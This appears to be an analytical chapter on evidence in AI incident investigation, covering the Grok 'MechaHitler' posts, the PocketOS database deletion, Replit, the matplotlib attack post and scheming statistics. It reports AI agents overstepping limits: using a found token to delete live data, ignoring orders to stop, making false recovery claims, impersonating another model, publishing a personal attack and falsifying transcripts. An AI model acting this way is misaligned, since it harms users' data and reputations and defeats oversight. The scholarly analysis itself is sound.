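The Grok case differs because the model may not have been the part that changed. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) notes that the posts appeared a day before the planned release of Grok 4, so a careless reader could easily blame the new model. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) even carries a photograph captioned "Elon Musk's xAI Launches Grok 4".

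Elon Musk, who owns xAI, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", then blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer. Late on 11 July, the company gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update was live for 16 hours.

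xAI searched for the lines responsible by running ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what difference each one makes, and identified three instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. KOST 103.5 quotes the company as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

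If xAI is right, a database entry that attributes the failure to a model version has the wrong component. The same model would have behaved differently on 6 July, and a newer model given the same instructions might have failed in the same way.

Still, xAI's explanation is better evidence of what triggered the failure than of everything that contributed to it. The instructions could have triggered the posts while the model's training determined how it responded to those instructions. To separate the effects of instructions and training, xAI would have to give several models the same instructions and threads and compare their replies. The statement in Engadget mentions no such comparison. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, judged that Grok's training probably played a part too. xAI also had a commercial reason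 to clear its model, because it had just launched the next one.

Other changes that week make attribution harder. Czopek reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked about an update released on 4 July and whether earlier tests had shown problems in "the model". But xAI's explanation centres on the code change of 7 July. A screenshot from 8 July would look the same whichever change was responsible, and only xAI could examine the system's components to find out.

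### Asking a system what it is

A language model has no reliable way to inspect its own version, so its answer can be wrong when someone asks which model it is. The answer may come from its training data, which can contain text of other companies' chatbots identifying themselves. The model may also repeat a name from the system prompt, where the operator can write anything, or from the user's messages.

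In one incident in the data of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a user wanted an agent running on a Kimi model to start Claude Opus. According to the study's summary, the agent failed and then presented itself as Opus for seven hours. It invented capabilities and stories about an "Opus quant" before admitting that it was not Opus. A screenshot taken during those hours would have shown "Claude Opus" making false claims, and a reader could reasonably have blamed Anthropic's model.

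The study cites one X post for the case, so "reportedly" is the right word. The confession is no stronger evidence than the claim it replaced, since both are a system's statements about itself, and chatbots often agree with users who challenge them. An error message from the failed attempt to start Opus would be much stronger evidence, as would an Anthropic account showing no usage during those seven hours.

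Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case under strategic deception. The agent may instead have picked up the name from the conversation, but this makes no difference for identifying the model, because the name was wrong either way. An opinion article in China-US Focus (2026) calls Kimi's habit of identifying itself as Claude an "identity crisis" and refers to Kimi as a clone. The habit is also weak evidence of copying, because a model could learn to call itself Claude from the many Claude conversations on the public web.

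Chatbots are no more reliable about the causes of their own failures. Engadget reports that after xAI restored Grok, the bot told a user that "deprecated code" had turned it into an echo for extremist posts. That matches the company's explanation, but Grok could have taken it from xAI's posts, so it does not count as a second source.

### Statistical tests of identity

Researchers have developed better tests, mainly for customers who suspect that an API provider is charging for one model and serving a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluates several methods, including asking the model its name, comparing its benchmark scores, and checking the probabilities it assigns to words. It also describes how a dishonest provider could defeat them by withholding the probabilities, sending recognisable benchmark questions to the genuine model, or substituting the cheaper model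 on a random subset of requests.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares the service with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computers. Suppose the tester generates 99 answers to a prompt with the authentic copy, gets one answer from the service, and ranks all 100 by some numerical measure. If both are the same model with the same settings, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th, so its ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, the service is probably running a different model or different settings.

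Zhu and colleagues designed the test to avoid query patterns that a provider could detect, because a provider that detected them might send the tester's requests to the genuine model. They tried the test on complete model substitutions and on subtler changes, such as harmful fine-tuning (further training) and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

Honest providers' answers from the same model can differ slightly because they run it with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first adjusting for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. It then counts the answers that still look unusual for the genuine model and compares that number with the range from legitimate setups. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services in the trial. It could detect, with a few hundred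 queries that cost cents in API charges, a provider that substituted another model on 10% of requests.

These tests need live access, which an investigator with an old screenshot doesn't have. A screenshot usually contains one or two answers to prompts that somebody else chose. The tester also needs a reference to compare against. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model such as Kimi K2.5, but outsiders cannot run their own copy of Claude.

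Even a successful test only shows how the service behaves while the test is running. If an audit finds that a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, it still can't show whether that model handled a particular conversation last month.

### What a failed replication shows

Without a log, investigators often enter the same prompt again to see whether the failure recurs. Suppose it happens with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

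(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives 30%) |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that fails about three times in every hundred can still produce 100 clean runs in a row. Clean runs are even weaker evidence against rarer failures, which viral posts are likely to capture because popular chatbots are used so often. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear about 100 times in a million uses. An investigator who ran the prompt 100 times would miss it 99% of the time, so failing to reproduce it would not show that the original screenshot was fake.

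The runs must also be independent. At the lowest temperature setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 100 repetitions may add little to the first. Repetitions within one conversation can influence each other, and separate chats can do the same if the account has memory switched on.

The bound applies to the original incident only if the model, settings and context are unchanged. By the time Microsoft confirmed that Bing used GPT-4, it had already curbed the chatbot's tendency to get into disputes, according to GeekWire. A polite answer in mid-March was therefore no evidence that the hostile ones in February were fabricated. For an outsider with a screenshot, the missing context may be just as important, because running the visible prompt 100 times without the user's custom instructions or earlier messages does not recreate the original conditions.

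A successful replication can also mislead. Within days of Grok 4's launch, users reported that its most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, gave its surname as Hitler. TechIssuesToday (2025) quotes one who said that people had replicated the answer "repeatedly". *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently* (Willison, 2025) quotes a statement in which xAI says that the model had no surname and searched the internet for one, where it could find a viral meme about "MechaHitler". If that is correct, the users were reproducing the effects of publicity about the 8 July incident, and their results did not show that the original fault was still there. xAI then changed the prompts again, so anyone who asked the question later was testing a different system.

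## What the system did and why

An investigator who knows which model was involved may still be unsure what it did and why. Users can usually observe the damage directly, but they mostly have to infer the cause, and details can change with each retelling. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a good case to study because the victim's first account, the hosting company's reply and more than a dozen retellings are all public.

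### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X on 25 April, the day after it happened, in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, a key that lets software give commands to another service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, which turned out to hold the live database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old.

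He published the command and what he called a verbatim reply from the agent explaining its actions, but not the task he had given the agent, the exact question that prompted the reply, or the session log.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He reproduces the same command and confirms that Railway's system carried it out immediately, because this route lacked the 48-hour delay that applied to deletions from the company's dashboard. Railway has its own records of the request, the token's permissions and the backups, so it is an independent source on those points. But the agent's session ran on PocketOS's side, so Abdelwahab is probably relying on Crane when he writes that the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Their agreement about the agent's reasoning therefore adds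 very little evidence.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process steered users towards a broad one. Both accept that this token allowed the deletion, so their dispute is about who should have prevented it.

Crane later showed more of the evidence to ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling AI agents. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* reports that on camera he went through his project rules, the session log and the file containing the token. The article doesn't reproduce any of the log, but the log evidently survived, unlike those in most viral cases.

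### How the retellings differ

Anysphere makes Cursor, but some articles attributed it to other companies. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) stated below the headline that Anthropic operates Cursor, although the article later correctly describes Anthropic as the model's supplier. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) of ABC News described Cursor as Railway's code editor. Crane had accused Cursor of failing to enforce safeguards it advertised, and readers of either article could easily blame the wrong company for that alleged failure.

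Some reports also attributed quotations to the wrong speaker. The agent opened its reply with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", in quotation marks, and then admitted to guessing. ServiceNow found the phrase in Crane's project rules, so the agent was quoting an instruction. But ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, wrote that Cursor "swore" when Crane questioned it. Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, attributed the next few sentences of the reply to Crane, so the founder appears to admit that he guessed and did not verify. In Mallett's headline, the agent apologises, but the reply in Crane's post contains no apology.

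The biggest addition comes from Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), which reported that the agent had misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". That phrase appears in neither Crane's account nor Abdelwahab's, and the article gives no source for it. Crane called the task routine and wrote that the agent deleted the volume on its own initiative. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told it to delete a database. If the command was real, the agent misjudged how much it had been told to delete, whereas on Crane's account it had no order to delete anything. Business Today also wrote that PocketOS had granted the agent access to Railway through a key, but Crane wrote that the agent found the key itself.

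Reports about the lost data differ partly because the facts changed. Crane posted while he still believed that three months of records were gone. He had good reason to believe this, since Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted its backups. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. But Railway kept separate backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all of it back.

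Some articles still give an incomplete or unclear account of the recovery. Raj's, published on 28 April, does not mention it. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour, but also that a three-month gap remains. On 4 May, Chandler (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS had recovered from its three-month-old backup, and later in the article quoted Railway as having restored the user's data. Both could have happened in turn, but the article does not explain this. Live Science handled the recovery better, adding Railway's statement to *'I violated every principle I was given'* after publication and noting the update.

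Reports can also seem to contradict each other when they measure different periods. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, while Mallett gives two days. The 30 minutes start when Railway's chief executive contacted Crane, and the two days start at the deletion.

Neither Crane nor Railway's blog post gives the length of the outage, though several articles put it at 30 hours. Crane had written of a "30-hour timeline" and complained that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup.

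| Statement in circulation | Basis | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| One command deleted the live volume | Post and Railway | Railway confirms the command; PocketOS is the source for an agent having sent it |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Post | Railway's blog post gives no duration |
| Nobody asked for a deletion | Post; Railway repeats it | The original task is unpublished |
| The agent misread an order to clean up resources | Neither | Business Today names no source |
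| Anthropic or Railway runs Cursor | Neither | Anysphere makes it |
| The agent apologised | Neither | The published reply contains no apology |
| PocketOS permanently lost three months of data | Post, before the recovery | Railway later reported recovering everything |
| The outage lasted 30 hours | Neither | The post counts hours without an answer about recovery |

Incident databases can preserve such errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, includes the 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. The human-edited entry for *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly", links to Crane's post and mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

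### What a machine's confession is worth

Crane presented the agent's reply as a written confession, and most of the coverage repeated the term. According to the reply, the agent guessed, acted without permission and did not read Railway's documentation. A language model produces such a reply by generating a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including the new question. It has no stored record of its motives to consult. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they have done.

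Such a reply can still be accurate, because the conversation may include the commands the agent ran and their results. Each claim needs a separate check. The prompts would show whether Crane asked for a deletion, and the tool calls would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. But no ordinary log can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment, because that is a claim about what it believed at the time. Any reasoning text it produced before the deletion would be better evidence, though not proof, because a model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its action.

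It also matters whether Crane asked his question in the same session. If he did, the model's own actions were still in its context. In a new session, it would have had only what Crane told it or what it could find in his files. ServiceNow's interviewer asked him about this, but the article refers readers to a video for the answer.

The agent also overstated its violations when it wrote that it had broken "every principle". The rule it cited forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as worded, even if it ignored the obvious intention. Chandler and ServiceNow both describe a ban on all destructive commands, and Crane's file may contain such a rule, but the agent's reply does not quote one.

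People tend to believe a fluent explanation, even when they know it may be unreliable. A ServiceNow article warns that an agent's account may have no causal connection to what happened, but also cites the confession as evidence that the model understood the rules, and concludes that the model did not fail. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical, asking how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just contributed to a major mistake to apportion the blame accurately.

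In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), independent researcher Brianne Lee tested whether models that explain their errors well also make good judgements. She collected three handwritten exam answers about happiness from students aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Lee asked six models to match the answers to their writers. In 603 sessions, she then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

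In the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% average for random guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88%, and it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly with an average confidence of 67%. Despite its poor accuracy, DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, so a model can diagnose its errors articulately while being very bad at the task.

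Lee used only three texts on one topic, and a program counted references to stereotyping by searching for part of the word. Her study also cannot show that the explanations were false. The models did tend to assign the formal answer to an adult, so "I relied on a stereotype" may well be correct. But the models already had the right answers when they wrote this, and anyone could have reached the same conclusion by comparing those answers with the models' choices, without access to how the models chose.

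A more direct test of faithfulness would be to change something that affects a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the change. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies that found models' explanations sometimes systematically leave out the factors behind a decision.

Some evidence suggests that models can report on themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes training models to predict how they would behave under different conditions. The models' behaviour then drifted from the training examples, but their predictions followed the new behaviour more closely than the old examples. This suggests a causal link between what such a model does and what it reports. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report should count as introspection only if such a link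 exists.

These results suggest that models can sometimes know something about their own behaviour. But the experiments involved special training and measured many predictions, whereas Crane had a single answer to an angry question. Nobody has shown that the model's internal state at the time of the deletion caused that answer.

### Replit and the data that could not be restored

An agent's statements about the outside world are easier to test than its statements about its own motives. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database despite an instruction to make no changes. According to Lemkin, the agent told him he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

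The successful rollback shows that the agent was wrong, but not that it lied. To prove a lie, an investigator would have to show that the agent had information about the rollback feature and contradicted it. If the agent never checked, it may have produced a plausible answer about databases in general. The false statement also made the damage look worse than it was, which would be odd if the agent was trying to hide its mistake. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data and misreported test results, which would be stronger evidence of concealment if the logs confirmed it.

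Crane's first account was also too pessimistic about recovery, but for a different reason. He relied on Railway's documentation and dashboard, which made the backups appear to be missing. Readers can't see this difference in a retelling that reports only that "the data were gone."

Later coverage of PocketOS has also distorted the Replit case. In *‘I Violated Every Principle’*, Landes refers to similar "incidents at Replit and SaaStr", as if Replit and its customer SaaStr had suffered separate failures.

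### Who decided to attack a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike the PocketOS case, the February 2026 dispute over matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, left a public record of most of the agent's visible actions. The account MJ Rathbun, run by an agent using OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The account then published a blog post attacking him by name as a prejudiced gatekeeper and linked to it in the GitHub discussion.

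GitHub's pages show the proposed code, the rejection, the link and the order they appeared in. Anyone could read them on the site instead of trusting a screenshot. But they establish only what the account did. As with Moltbook, a person could have written, ordered or approved the post.

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as an experiment. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reviewing the post before it appeared, and released the instructions that defined the agent's personality. The instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and push back when challenged.

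That makes an unsupervised attack more plausible, but the operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering it. Outsiders cannot check the denial without the agent's complete log. Even if the denial is true, the operator's instructions probably made a combative response more likely. "Autonomous" is too vague here, because it could mean that nobody ordered the post, that nobody approved it, or that nobody had encouraged such behaviour.

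Press coverage of the case then led to another AI failure. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. He pointed this out, and the site retracted the article, explaining that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The reporter had used AI tools while gathering material from Shambaugh's blog. The error differed from the one in Raj's article on PocketOS, which attributed real words to the wrong speaker. In both cases, a reader could find the mistake by checking the original post.

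### A hypothetical retold as a test

Tracing a viral post to its original source does not help if that source is wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing in the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that the drone killed its human operator when the operator refused permission to attack, and that after being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

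The society published a summary of his talk, and news outlets around the world reported the story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

The journalists who reported a simulated test repeated the account fairly accurately, so comparing their articles with the summary would not have revealed a problem. Asking for the date of the test, the name of the simulator or a record of a single run might have. The story was also easy to believe because systems do sometimes earn their reward in ways their designers did not intend, but that is not evidence that this test took place.

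### A disputed cause at Amazon

In December 2025, a 13-hour disruption in one region of China affected a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any programming tool or a manual change.

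These explanations are compatible. The agent may have picked a destructive solution, and the permissions may have allowed it to go ahead. Amazon's answer identifies a weakness it could fix but does not rule out a poor choice by Kiro. Amazon also has an interest in blaming the permissions, because it sells Kiro.

A retelling can easily omit the dispute. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* mentions the outage in one sentence, which attributes it to the coding tool's unexpected deletion and leaves out Amazon's objection. To judge how much Kiro contributed, an investigator would need to know what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved it before it ran.

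### Scheming or malfunction

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who studied posts on X, counted both covert scheming and open disobedience as "scheming-related". The PocketOS deletion happened after their collection period, but on Crane's account it would meet this wider definition. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the event as unintentional and due to a lack of capability or robustness.

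Both labels can be accurate, because one is about whether the action matched what the user wanted and the other is about whether the harm was intended. It is misleading, though, to treat everything in the wider category as scheming. Chandler reports the study's 698 incidents as instances of "scheming", then describes them as "covert, deceptive or unrequested actions", but an unrequested action can be an ordinary mistake.

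The best argument for studying these events as possible scheming is that the behaviour can be dangerous whatever is happening inside the model. An ordinary program that lacks a valid credential usually stops with an error. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent looked for another credential and used it. An agent that works around obstacles may also work around safeguards, so blocking one route may only lead it to try another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that disregarding instructions, circumventing safeguards and lying to users could be early forms of more serious scheming in more capable systems. Researchers who wait for proof of a hidden motive could miss that development.

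The best argument for calling the events malfunctions is that ordinary causes are often enough to explain them. At PocketOS, a wrong assumption about which environment the volume belonged to, a token with too many permissions and a delete command that took effect immediately would together cause the deletion without any hidden goal. Talk of scheming can also distract from fixing the problem. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours, which protects customers whether an agent is confused or deceptive.

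A weaker version of this argument relies on how language models work. David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, told Chandler that they are "next-token predictors" and cannot tell true from false. But a system that works by predicting tokens could still mislead people in systematic ways, just as a chess program can set a trap even though it only calculates moves.

Researchers would need to look for a pattern in an agent's false statements to distinguish deception from error. A confused agent should make false statements that sometimes help its task and sometimes hinder it. If the false statements mostly help, and become more common when the agent would benefit from concealment, deception is a better explanation. A single viral post cannot show such a pattern. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism of laboratory work on scheming, that it has tended to produce anecdotes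 rather than test hypotheses. They suggest using real incidents to develop hypotheses for later experiments.

On the public evidence, the agent in the PocketOS incident exceeded its instructions, but there is no sign that it tried to hide its actions. It is unclear whether the Replit agent's false statement about recovery was an attempt at concealment. The evidence of concealment is much stronger for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which falsified results in their own transcripts.

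## How many incidents there were

Knowing what one agent did doesn't show how often agents do the same thing. That requires a count, and people who write about AI failures often count different things under the same name. In one case from Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of posts on X, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. The story went viral, and 112 posts about it scored high enough to enter the study's data. The case could add 112 to a total that counts posts, one to a total that counts incidents, or several hundred to a total that counts emails.

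### Posts, reports, incidents and outputs

| Unit | What it counts | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Post | One message on a social media platform | 112 above the study's cut-off |
| Report | One source that describes an incident | Each article or post that an editor attaches to a database entry |
| Incident | One harmful or nearly harmful event | 1 |
| Variant | A separate incident with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm | Another user whose agent deleted email in the same way |
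| Victim | A person, group or organisation that suffered the harm | 1 |
| Output | One answer, image or action by the system | Hundreds of deletions |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has rules for distinguishing reports, incidents and variants, but it did not start with all of these categories. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. One described how small changes to a street sign could fool an image classifier. The editors created the "issue" category for such submissions.

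McGregor and colleagues created the "variant" because they expected too many events to record separately. The database had more than doubled in a year, to slightly over 400 incidents, and they thought generative models would soon make the curve "vertical". A chatbot can make nearly the same mistake with thousands of users. They also wanted to collect large numbers of inputs that had led to harm, for developers to use in safety tests.

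In 2022, a variant had to share "the same causative factors" as a known incident. Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide requires only "substantially similar" ones. This is more practical, since a screenshot seldom reveals the cause, but it leaves more to the editor's judgement. The guide also allows an entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, alongside entries for individual events within it. Both may be useful to someone searching the database, but anyone who adds up the rows will count those events twice.

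*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by the middle of 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, about four for each incident, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of those submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the total depends on what this small group reads as well as on how often AI systems fail.

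### How one event becomes several entries

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a much larger incident monitor. At about the same date it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, its term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the data come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

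Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor uses a rolling four-day window, so it may treat two articles about the same event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. Jer Crane posted about the deletion of PocketOS's database on 25 April 2026, and at least one news site was still publishing its first article about it on 4 May. An article that late could create a second entry. So could a lawsuit filed months after a death, although the AIID's editors would attach it to the original incident.

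The monitor also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, articles about a pattern rather than a single event. They searched the monitor for U.S. cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained.

They argue that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound, because so many harms go unreported. That may be true of a total, but it isn't safe to assume for a trend. The same search found eight entries but only one individual case for 2024. The raw entries then rose nearly tenfold, while the individual cases rose from one to three. The number of duplicates probably grows with public interest, because heavy coverage produces more articles over a longer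 period.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an analysis of the OECD's data, uses a more cautious measure, dividing the coverage into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the total. This shows where the press focuses, but a theme's share can fall while its number of articles rises. If total coverage doubles from 1,000 articles to 2,000 and a theme's share falls from 10% to 8%, the theme still grows from 100 articles to 160.

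### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues publish the number of items left at each stage of their study of X, so readers can see where the unit of counting changes.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 | | Posts |
| Screening by a cheap model | 183,420 | 5.4% | Posts |
| Score of 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% | Posts |
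| Deduplication | 698 | 78% | Incidents |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the 183,420 posts "transcripts" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe them as reports that "may or may not be credible". Their search required each post to have an image or a share link, and an image need not show a conversation. The form that the scoring model filled in for each post had options for a screenshot without a transcript and for a description only, so they could have counted the transcripts, but they do not publish that breakdown. A reader of the abstract may think that they analysed 183,420 recorded conversations with AI systems, when the true number is unknown and probably much smaller.

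Deduplication, which merges several reports of one incident, took three stages. The first compared the one- or two-sentence summaries that the scoring model had written. The software turned each summary into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, giving more weight to words that were common in that summary and rare in the others. It then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, A and B:

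similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The similarity score is 0 if two summaries share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The software grouped posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups.

People can describe one event in very different words, so the second stage compared groups by product and action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data". It merged two groups if they shared such a pair, all their posts fell within 60 days of each other, and their average similarity was at least 0.15. After 119 merges, 690 groups remained.

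Under these rules, the software counts one event twice if it misses a match and merges two events into one if it makes a false match. False matches can also form chains. If a December post matches one from January, and the January post matches one from March, all three end up in one group, even though the first and last are more than 60 days apart.

The third stage was a review of every group with three or more posts. It merged two groups about the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. It broke up a chain of six posts about Claude deleting data because each post described a different loss, from a mobile app's folder to a set of bookmarks. Splitting another group, about Replit, brought the total to 698. The paper calls this stage manual, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had scored the posts, as the tool for "manual review". It is unclear how much of the checking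 a person did.

The Replit correction looks wrong. The review turned five posts into five incidents, but by the paper's description, one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up about a codebase that Replit had wiped, and a third was a round-up of several agents' failures. That leaves two incidents. The first, the loss of a live database during a freeze on changes, closely resembles the one Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The reviewers split the posts partly because they spanned 93 days, yet they kept together 11 posts, spanning 90 days, about Claude deleting a home directory.

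Correcting this would lower the total by only about three. Other errors are likely, because the reviewers did not check groups of two posts and the second stage could not help with products missing from its list of 20. But there were few duplicates outside the viral stories. According to the published group sizes, nine incidents account for 161 of the 895 posts. The other 689 incidents come from 734 posts, so at least 644 incidents, or 92% of the total, rest on a single qualifying post. The total therefore depends far more on whether those posts are accurate than on whether the software merged them correctly.

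The cut-off score matters more too.

| Minimum score | Incidents | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the cut-off by one point removes nearly three-quarters of the incidents. No single cut-off is correct, because a lower score may reflect either weaker evidence or a less serious act. Still, Chandler's article reported 698 instances of "scheming", although that figure counts the wider category of "scheming-related" incidents.

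### Whether incidents rose fivefold

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study period, from 12 October to 12 November 2025, and 319 in the last 32, from 9 February to 12 March 2026. The rate rose 4.9-fold, from about two incidents a day to about ten.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase. One of the tests, the Mann-Whitney U test, compares every day in the first period with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in nearly all of the 1,024 pairs, for a score of 1,017 out of a possible 1,024.

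A more serious possibility is that people were posting more about AI misbehaviour. To test this, the researchers used the posts that had passed the first screening as a baseline. These rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. If incidents had grown only as fast, there would have been about 110 in the last period instead of 319. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of about 1.3. The comparison controls for growth in X's audience for the subject and for opinion of AI becoming more negative in general.

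They also fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, assuming that the expected number of incidents grew by a constant percentage each day. The estimated growth rate was 0.013 a day on a logarithmic scale, or about 47% a month. Adding the volume of both kinds of post to the model reduced the estimate to 0.008, or about 27% a month, so more than half of the growth rate remained after accounting for the amount of discussion.

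What the baselines leave out is clearer if the count is written as a product:

incidents counted = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures posted with good evidence × share of those posts that the method catches

The researchers used the same method throughout, so the last factor probably changed little, but any of the other three could have grown. If people used agents two and a half times as much in February as in October, and became twice as likely to post convincing evidence when something went wrong, the count would rise fivefold even if the systems failed no more often.

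Neither baseline measures AI use. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several more capable coding models followed before March. An agent with access to someone's email and files can do damage that a chatbot can't, so a shift from chatbots to agents would produce more incidents even if the number of AI users stayed the same.

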